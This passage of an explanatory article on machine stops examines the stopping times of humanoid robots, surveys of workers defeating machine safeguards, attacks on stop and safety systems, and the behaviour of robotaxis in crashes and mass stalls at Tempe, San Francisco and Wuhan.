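| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 |
| Robot's software receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1,000 |

With the measured radio delay, the slowest times add up to about 1.1 seconds, including one second for the robot to halt. If the message doesn't arrive, a watchdog can take up to 192 milliseconds to trigger the stop, which raises the worst case to almost 1.3 seconds.

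At ISO's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the width of the cell. A robot walking towards the person would shorten the gap further. Ding and colleagues don't give a final safety distance for their cell, but based on these times, a humanoid that stops this slowly seems to need either a lot of empty floor around it or a fence.

Stopping the humanoid robot faster could push it past the point where it can recover its balance and make it fall. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it first has to put that foot down in the right place. A quicker stop is nearly always safer for an ordinary machine, so its designers can aim for the shortest time the brakes allow, whereas a humanoid's designer has to find the shortest stop that keeps it upright at the worst moment of a step.

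Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They interrupted the connection three times in each of four ways, including switching off the radio access point and disconnecting its antenna. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to establish much about safety. Even if the robot fell in one halt out of five, it would complete twelve trials without falling about 7 per cent of the time. The group has not yet reported how often the system stops needlessly or how far the robot travels before halting at different speeds.

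Such a halt may not qualify as an emergency stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1. But this robot needs power for as long as it stands, so the halt seems closer to category 2, which ISO doesn't allow for emergency stops. Either the rule will need an exception for machines that have to balance, or the robot will have to sit or crouch before its power goes off.

According to Ding and colleagues, there is no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids yet. The standards for industrial robots, revised in 2025, and for driverless trucks assume that stopping the machine or removing its power makes it safe. In 2025, ISO began a project, ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. Some researchers train a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to halt it before it loses that ability. This may prevent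 falls, but the network produces a probability learned from data, which is hard to turn into the guaranteed failure rate that certification requires. In the meantime, Ding and colleagues suggest keeping the walking speed low enough for the robot to recover and adding physical protection against falls.

### Brakes that released after an hour

A machine that needs stored power to stay stopped can become dangerous long after it stops. At about 3.40 in the morning on 5 November 2018, a BHP ore train with 268 loaded wagons stopped on a downhill slope in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) found that a connector between wagons had come apart and that the loss of the electrical signal had automatically applied the emergency brakes. The disconnected wagons used battery power to keep their brakes on until their control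 units shut down after 60 minutes, as designed, and released them. The driver should have moved a handle to vent the air pipe running along the train, which would have held the wagons with the conventional air brakes. BHP's procedure relied on drivers to remember this step, and the company had not clearly explained why it mattered. The driver left the cab without doing it and was still applying handbrakes, wagon by wagon, when the train rolled away. An automatic protection system detected the movement and sent braking commands, but they went to the electronic brakes that had just released, and the system could not vent the pipe. With nobody in the cab, the train reached 162 km/h and ran for about 91 kilometres before controllers switched it to another track to derail it. The derailment destroyed two locomotives and 245 wagons but injured nobody. BHP now requires drivers to confirm, before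 they leave the cab, that they have moved the handle and that the pressure in the pipe is zero.

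## Who disables or misuses stops, and why?

A stop can also fail because someone disabled it. Defeating a safeguard means making it ineffective on purpose, for instance by removing a switch or bridging its contacts. The train crews who blocked their pedals and the motorists who hung weights on their steering wheels were defeating safeguards. The best figures on how common this is come from two surveys of German industry.

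### How many safeguards do people defeat?

HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV, paid for the first study. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a short questionnaire for about a thousand safety experts with a detailed one on about 200 defeated machines. The full German report, which DGUV has put online, puts the number of people at 940, of whom only about 65 per cent were inspectors or safety professionals. The rest were company staff attending training courses. The respondents' average estimate was that just under 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this figure into 14 per cent defeated permanently and 23 per cent temporarily.

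IFA, DGUV's research institute, ran the second survey between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people answered, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17.2 per cent. The estimate for woodworking and metalworking was 39.6 per cent.

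The two surveys can't be compared directly, because the first counted devices and the second counted machines. A machine with three devices counts as defeated if any one of them is. If 37 per cent of devices were defeated independently, three-quarters of such machines would have at least one defeated device. Defeated devices probably cluster on the same machines, so the real share would be lower. Even so, the 39.6 per cent in the second survey could be an improvement. Most of IFA's respondents thought defeating had become less common over the previous ten years, and under a fifth thought it had increased.

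All of these percentages are averages of people's estimates. HVBG's team considered a full count, but it would have meant inspecting some 133,000 metalworking companies. IFA recruited people at trade fairs and through social media, which may have attracted those who already worried about the problem. Their answers also varied widely. But even if the true share of permanently defeated machines were 1 per cent instead of 10, people would still disable safeguards far more often than faulty components do.

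The number of injuries is less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports about 10,000 a year in Germany. Otto's *Checklist* (2019) cites an expert estimate that defeating safeguards causes a quarter of accidents on stationary machines. German accident statistics had no category for defeated safeguards when HVBG began its study, so such figures probably depend on judgement too. The 202 machines that inspectors examined for HVBG had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, not all caused by the defeated safeguard.

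The two surveys are mainly evidence about protective stops, because neither reports how often people disable emergency stop buttons. In IFA's survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as gates with a switch. The figure was 32 per cent for fixed guards and 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. Workers have much less reason to disable an emergency stop button, because it doesn't interfere with their work until someone presses it.

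### What people gain by it

Otto argues that people defeat a protective device only if it gets in the way of operating the machine. The 202 machines in the HVBG study mostly fit this explanation. Workers had defeated safeguards on 100 of them for automatic operation, and 60 of those had no safe way to do the manual work that automatic operation still required. They had defeated safeguards on 82 for special work such as setting up, and 63 of those had no safe way to do it. On some automatic lathes, for example, the set-up mode turned the workpiece too slowly for smoothing it with emery cloth, so workers defeated the safeguard and did the job in automatic mode.

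These numbers would be more convincing with a comparison group. The inspectors filled in the detailed questionnaire only for machines with a defeated safeguard, so the study doesn't establish how many machines with intact safeguards also lacked a safe way to do the work. If the share were just as high among them, the missing modes would explain very little. That seems unlikely, because a worker who can't do a job with the guard closed has to open it or leave the job undone.

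When asked what they gained, about a quarter of the operators mentioned faster work or higher output, and a similar share mentioned a better view of the process. About 9 per cent said the work was impossible otherwise.

Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. One way to do it is with a spare actuator, the part on a gate that signals to the safety switch that the gate is closed. The spare can give the same signal while the gate is open. Manufacturers of safety switches privately confirmed that they sold considerably more actuators than switches. Workers could have quickly restored the safeguard in about 90 per cent of cases. But when they had defeated one for a particular job, they left it defeated for automatic operation more than two-thirds of the time.

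Familiarity makes this easier. Inspectors rated the danger at these machines 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while the operators rated it 2.5. Both may have been describing their experience accurately. Suppose a defeated guard leads to one serious injury in every 200 years of work. Four out of five people who worked at such a machine for 40 years would never be hurt, and would have good reason to think it safe. But a company with 200 such machines would average one serious injury a year.

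### Scoring a jam

IFA turned these findings into a matrix for predicting where people will be tempted to bypass safeguards. Designers, buyers and owners of machines can fill it in, and DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains the method. ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards, has since adopted it, and DGUV also has a web application for it, *MaSeM*.

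The assessor takes one protective device at a time and lists every task that people do behind it. For each task, someone who knows the machine answers whether the task is permitted in the operating mode people would use, and whether they can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the device is high. If both are yes, the assessor scores each possible benefit of working without the device as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). The incentive is "present" if any benefit scores + or ++, and low otherwise.

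The table below applies the method to the gate of the robot cell described at the beginning, where an arm loads a lathe. The scores are invented, every task is in a permitted mode, and the table includes only three of the benefits.

| Task behind the gate | Possible without defeating? | Saves time | Better view | Fewer interruptions | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
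| Removing a jammed part | Yes | ++ | 0 | ++ | Present |
| Watching the gripper up close to see why parts jam | No | – | – | – | High |
| Weekly cleaning | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |

The gate's overall result is the worst result for any task, in this case high. DGUV forbids averaging because a worker who defeats the gate for an occasional job may leave it defeated. By DGUV's criteria, a machine with this result is unsafe and shouldn't carry the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

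For the third task, a designer could add a mode in which the arm moves slowly while the worker holds an enabling device. The incentive for that task would then drop to "present", or to low if the slow movement added no time. Removing a jammed part needs a different solution, since the worker can already do it safely and only wants to do it faster.

The matrix identifies impossible tasks well but assesses the rest crudely. It gives one slight benefit the same weight as several clear ones, and a jam once a year the same weight as a jam every half hour. DGUV also acknowledges that a rating of "present" doesn't establish whether anyone will defeat the device, which depends on the people and the company.

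Safety researchers in Quebec developed a broader tool for machines already in use, with 72 possible incentives for bypassing safeguards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes a trial in which five safety practitioners applied it to 18 machines in four plants. Workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities assessed, mostly for productivity reasons. The practitioners chose the machines and activities partly because they knew of bypassing there, so this rate isn't typical. They liked the tool, but the trial couldn't test whether it predicts bypassing, because the tool's rating depends partly on whether workers already bypass the safeguard.

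### Nuisance stops and slow restarts

When IFA asked which tasks led people to defeat safeguards most often, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, ahead of setting up and repair. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists avoiding interruptions among eleven possible benefits of defeating a device.

Suppose the lathe in the example jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift. Each time someone opens the gate, returning the arm to its starting position, resetting the safeguard and restarting the program takes four minutes. That adds up to 48 minutes, a tenth of the shift. A worker who spends 12 minutes defeating the gate switch recovers that time by the third jam. If the designer cut the restart to 15 seconds, the loss would fall to three minutes a shift, and the worker would need four shifts to recover the 12 minutes. Preventing the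 jams would be better still.

The restart shouldn't become automatic, though. The driverless forklift in Washington State had no slow restart after stopping for an obstacle, and it crushed the man who cleared the obstacle. ISO requires a deliberate reset, which prevents such accidents, but every extra step also gives workers a reason to bypass the safeguard. Designers therefore need a reset that is deliberate but quick, and that workers perform from a place where they can see the danger zone clearly.

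A nuisance stop takes as much time as a necessary one and leads people to think the safeguard is usually wrong. A more sensitive safeguard can therefore be less safe. If a sensor detects 99 per cent of people who enter a danger zone but trips so often that workers switch it off a quarter of the time, it protects people in about 74 per cent of entries. A sensor that detects only 95 per cent but is always left on would protect far more of them. Engineers can also be tempted to disable safeguards. Uber's engineers had disabled a braking system on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

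One remedy is a safeguard that people notice only when they are in danger. Where workers often reach into a machine, DGUV suggests a light curtain may suit them better than a door, because they don't have to open and close anything. In IFA's survey, such devices were defeated less often, which is consistent with this. But a light curtain can't block parts that fly out of the machine, and one that trips on dust or swarf will soon annoy people as much as a door.

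### Operators, designers or managers?

Operators usually defeat machine guards themselves, and some have poor reasons. In the HVBG study, 40 of the 100 machines whose safeguards had been defeated for automatic operation had a safe way to do the manual work. Nearly a third of operators considered the safeguard unnecessary and a form of harassment. Some of the practical complaints are also doubtful. Operators of machining centres, which drill and mill parts inside an enclosure, often said that the guard blocked their view, but the HVBG study notes that coolant and flying chips would obscure the work even with the door open.

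Tomei blames machine designers for making safe work so inconvenient that people have a reason to avoid it. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* likewise gives shortcomings in the machine's safety concept as the most common reason. More than half of the machines in the HVBG study were about ten years old or newer, so outdated equipment isn't a sufficient excuse. Manufacturers' service staff had shown people how to defeat the safeguard in 19 of the 202 cases, and in ten the machine came with the means to do it. In IFA's later survey, 21 per cent of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards at their companies.

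Small savings also matter. According to DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), switch makers supply screws that can't be undone, to keep actuators in place, but machine builders usually don't use them. DGUV says the manufacturer is responsible for providing safe modes for setup, maintenance and troubleshooting, and the company using the machine is responsible for running it safely.

Managers often know what is happening. Companies tolerated the defeating in almost 60 per cent of the HVBG cases, and in about 14 per cent someone expected the operator to do it. In IFA's survey, half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 17 per cent could definitely say there had been none. DGUV compares the two groups:

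| | Defeating tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The last row appears to be the share of respondents who knew of such an accident, since the survey didn't collect accident rates per worker. DGUV reads the table as evidence that managers' behaviour has a huge influence. It probably has some, but the question makes the link look stronger than it is. The more safeguards workers defeat, the more likely a superior is to notice one, and a superior usually finds out after an accident, so some correlation would appear even if managers' attitudes made no difference.

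The data suggest that design and management matter more than individual recklessness. Most of the defeated machines lacked a safe way to do necessary work, and punishing operators doesn't fix that. But 40 of the machines did have a safe way, so better design won't be enough everywhere. Otto expects that over the 20 years or more a machine is in use, even a minor obstruction will eventually tempt someone to defeat a safeguard. Rules and supervision are still needed for those cases, not least to protect other people, since about 5 per cent of the operators in the HVBG study didn't know that the machine they were using had a defeated safeguard.

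### A stop signal that anyone can send

Workers who defeat safeguards usually want to keep a machine running, but outsiders may misuse a stop to halt one. Poland's Radio-Stop system lets a train driver or dispatcher who sees danger halt every equipped train within radio range. The signal isn't authenticated, so anyone who can transmit it can stop trains. On the evening of 25 August 2023, someone transmitted it near Szczecin in north-western Poland and stopped about 20 trains. Polish media reported that the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin were broadcast on the same channel. Traffic resumed within hours, and nobody was hurt. More unauthorised stops followed that weekend elsewhere in the country, and police arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a police officer.

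A train driver who sees a blocked track has seconds to warn trains run by other companies, so the radio stop signal has to work without a password or a prior connection, which also leaves it open to misuse. An emergency stop button on a factory wall is just as open, but whoever presses it has to stand next to it, often in front of colleagues, which discourages misuse. Someone sending a radio signal can be kilometres away and out of sight.

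Poland was already moving its railways to a digital radio network that authenticates its users. Authentication makes false stop signals harder to send, but it creates new ways for a real stop to fail, such as an expired key or a radio that hasn't registered with the network. It also can't prevent someone from blocking the signal. In October 2022, saboteurs cut cables serving the German railways' digital radio network, and trains across northern Germany stopped for about three hours because they couldn't run safely without it.

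On American freight trains, a device on the last wagon applies the brakes when it receives a radio command from the locomotive. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that weak authentication could let an outsider send such commands, causing a sudden stop or a brake failure. One of the researchers credited with finding the flaw first reported it in 2012. The railway industry plans to start replacing the equipment in 2026.

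How much abuse a stop system should tolerate depends on the harm a false stop can do. In Poland, false stops delayed passengers, whereas a real warning that failed to get through could cause a collision. A stop signal that anyone could send was therefore a defensible choice for decades, but it is a poor one now that radio equipment is cheap and a hostile state might want to disrupt the network. One compromise is to let many people trigger a stop but only a few release it, and to record who did each. This deters insiders more than strangers, and it helps only where standing still is safe.

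### Stops that intruders could switch off

A false stop is at least obvious. If an intruder disables a stop, nobody may notice until they need it.

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers work separately from the normal control system and shut the process down when, for example, pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attackers used malware, now known as Triton, designed to interfere with the controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. If the malware had worked unnoticed, the plant could have kept running through conditions that lead to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. In 2022, American prosecutors announced charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

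Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, updated their software and helped customers check for the malicious code. It also urged customers to isolate safety controllers from other networks and to keep each controller's physical key switch in the position that blocks reprogramming, except when engineers are changing the program. The key switch depends on the same habits as the factory safeguards, because an engineer who changes programs often will find it convenient to leave the key in the position that allows reprogramming.

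In 2020, the Spanish security company Alias Robotics disclosed weaknesses in mobile robots made by the Danish company MiR, which carry goods around factories and hospitals. One weakness could have let an intruder alter the safety program so that a robot no longer stopped for a person in its path. The robot would still have navigated normally, so its users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The weakness was found through research rather than an attack, and no injury is known to have resulted. MiR has since issued software updates and guidance on restricting access to the robots.

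Failure rates for safety circuits don't cover intrusions, because an intruder who can change the program can disable both channels at once. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software and connections against both accidental and deliberate corruption.

### Vehicles that their makers could stop

The outsider who can stop a machine is sometimes its manufacturer. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong inside a disused mine, to shield it from outside signals. Yutong had remote access to the bus for software updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but couldn't drive it remotely. An older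 bus from the Dutch company VDL, which Ruter also tested, couldn't receive software updates over the air.

Ruter didn't find that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way, and Yutong said that it followed the law and used the data for maintenance and improvement. The concern was that the company, a government or a hacker could use a connection meant for repairs to immobilise much of a city's fleet at once. Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and work on firewalls to keep control of the buses local. It could also disconnect a bus from the network, but the bus would then stop receiving remote updates, including security fixes.

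## What happens when a driverless car stops?

The designer of a fenced robot cell can work out in advance that standing still is safe, but a carmaker can't, because that depends on where the car is when it stops. A remote command that immobilises a bus at its depot inconveniences passengers, but the same command could kill them if the bus is on a level crossing.

A car in trouble has three options, and each can hurt someone. If it halts in its lane, another driver may run into it. If it pulls over, it has to drive further with the fault or damage that prompted the stop, perhaps across a cycle lane. Continuing is sometimes best, for instance in a tunnel or on railway tracks, but then everyone depends on a system that may already have failed.

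### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it tries to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. California's 2018 regulations called it a "low-risk operating condition", which doesn't require the car to stop.

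The SAE definition covers only the risk of a crash, so a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) could meet it while parked across the exit of a fire station.

Cruise (2024), a subsidiary of General Motors that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, sorted faults into five "degraded states". At the first level, the car worked to the end of its shift. At the second, it finished its trip and returned to base, and at the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, part of the main driving system had failed, so a backup slowed the car gradually and avoided places such as intersections. At the fifth, the main system had failed completely, and the car stopped quickly in its lane. The scale is sensible, but it leaves the most badly impaired cars in the most exposed places, because they have lost the abilities needed to pull over.

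### Who can ask for a stop?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in the desert in 2004 and 2005 and on the streets of a disused air base in 2007. Each vehicle carried a radio receiver that officials could set to run, pause or disable. "Pause" braked the vehicle but left it ready to continue, much like a category 2 stop, while "disable" shut it down. The vehicles also needed emergency stop buttons on the outside. In 2005 officials paused Stanley, Stanford University's eventual winner, to keep it from getting too close to the vehicle ahead. They disabled Caltech's entry, Alice, when it drove over a concrete barrier near the press. These controls suited a closed course, where officials watched every vehicle and a stopped one mostly got in the way of other driverless vehicles.

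Companies testing driverless cars on public roads put a safety driver behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver of an Uber test car could take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. Unfastening the seat belt also switched off the automated system. Except for braking, these actions only returned control to the driver, who still had to brake to stop the car.

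Passengers in a robotaxi can usually ask it to pull over through a screen or an app. The software chooses where to stop and may take a while to find a place, so this isn't an emergency stop. On Tesla's first robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025, the screen had separate buttons for pulling over and for stopping in the lane, so someone in the car had to choose between the risk of riding on and the risk of stopping in traffic. If a Waymo robotaxi can't continue, Waymo (2026) advises passengers to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out if they think that's better. Passengers can reach Waymo's support staff through the screen or the app, and the staff contact them if the software detects that the trip has been interrupted.

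Waymo's remote assistants answer queries from a car's software, such as whether the car can cross an intersection. The company can also command its whole fleet to pull over and park.

Police can use lights and a siren to pull over a driverless car, but some other police methods work less well. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic. Earlier that month, California had banned Waymo from its freeways after incidents including one in which a robotaxi tried to pass a rolling police road block (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

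Strangers can stop a robotaxi as well. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, two men stood in front of a Waymo there and harassed the woman inside while the car stayed where it was. A car should brake for people in the road, but this lets anyone hold it and its passengers in place. An emergency stop button on the outside, like those on DARPA's robots, would invite the same abuse, although it might also help someone trapped underneath.

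### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with a safety driver at the wheel. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened in the car |
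|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her, while slowing slightly for a planned turn |
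| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer round her; one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppression ended; alarm sounded and a gradual slowdown was due to begin |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | Safety driver turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded those positions. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no known direction. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

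Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver was supposed to take over. But the system did not alert the driver when the second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system would brake only if it could avoid the crash within set limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

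Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact and stayed within those limits would have hit her at about 50 km/h. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had reached that level after 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 23 km/h.

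The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which the system was designed to protect pedestrians. Even so, Volvo's system would probably have saved her life.

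With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the safety driver. She had looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A camera recorded her glances, but nothing in the car warned her to look up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least lessen the impact. The dashcam video shows the pedestrian for only about two seconds, but investigators who went back at the same hour could see much further than is visible in the video.

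The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber seems to bear more responsibility than that ranking suggests. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so a safety driver would see very few emergencies there, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. After the crash, it kept the Volvo's braking available during automated driving and let its own system brake as hard as possible even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

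### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that didn't last

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, later investigated how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash.

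The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking any later than that could not have prevented contact, and Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact and hit her at 30 km/h. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Then it drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath, reaching 12 km/h, before it stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact.

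The software detected the collision but wrongly recorded it as a side collision. It worked out the point of impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit, and just before the impact the relevant sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. If the software had recorded a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Its response to a side collision was to move to the outermost lane and then stop.

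The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to move. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software didn't classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had had either the correct point of impact or a correct map.

The woman's body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel had begun to turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car and triggered the final, immediate stop. The sensors had briefly detected her legs while she was underneath, but the software didn't identify or track them. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

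Remote staff had little chance to intervene, because the car made its final stop only seven seconds after it moved off again. In that time, someone watching by video in Arizona would have had to realise that the woman was underneath and send a command. According to notes from a later interview, one remote assistant saw the car "already pulling over".

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) describes the defect as a collision detection subsystem that could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash. Cruise said in a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International that the recall covered cases in which the car pulled over when it should have remained stationary. The new software made the car more likely to stay where it was. Cruise, whose cars had driven about five million miles, estimated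 in its recall filing that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

A car that stays put after a trivial bump can also do harm by blocking a busy road or causing another crash. But a car that has just hit something it can't identify should have to establish that it's safe to move before doing so, because in the worst case someone is lying underneath.

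California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators said the company hadn't told them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to rely on a video to disclose the dragging, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. A few months before General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, Cruise recalled another 1,194 cars because they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*).

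### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews even before the Cruise crash. In the months before August 2023, San Francisco's transport and fire officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That August, about ten Cruise cars stalled together in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival.

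On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car could go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

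A backlog like this can build up suddenly. Suppose 20 remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next request will take more than seven minutes to reach an assistant. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to disclose how many assistants it has per car.

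Waymo reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, and after more than 96 per cent of these the car drove on by itself. Requests began to surge at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

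Some of these stops happened in ordinary traffic and were unrelated to dark signals. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm, though. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, once taking almost an hour. Waymo wouldn't disclose how long its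 disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total delay.

Each car was following a cautious rule of asking for confirmation, which had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule failed this time because hundreds of cars needed the same help at once. Stalled cars can also trap one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

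Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queues, but it also makes Waymo rely more on the software at dark intersections.

### Fleet-wide stalls in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. A suspected system failure triggered the safety stops, which began at 8.57 p.m. (Caixin Global (2026)). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the failure may have affected about a tenth of them. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino (2026)).

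There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One man spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of the Third Ring Road while lorries sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video of the car's screen repeatedly cutting off his calls for help. His car was stable and stopped, so it arguably met the usual definition of a minimal risk condition, even though he was in considerable danger.

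Heavy traffic caused the next mass stall. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck near the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of battery power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. They blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). An electric robotaxi uses power for its sensors and computers even when standing still, and once the battery is flat it can't pull over or make way for an ambulance.

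In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars came to flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Refusing to drive into deep water is sensible, but a human driver would usually turn round or reverse out of the way.

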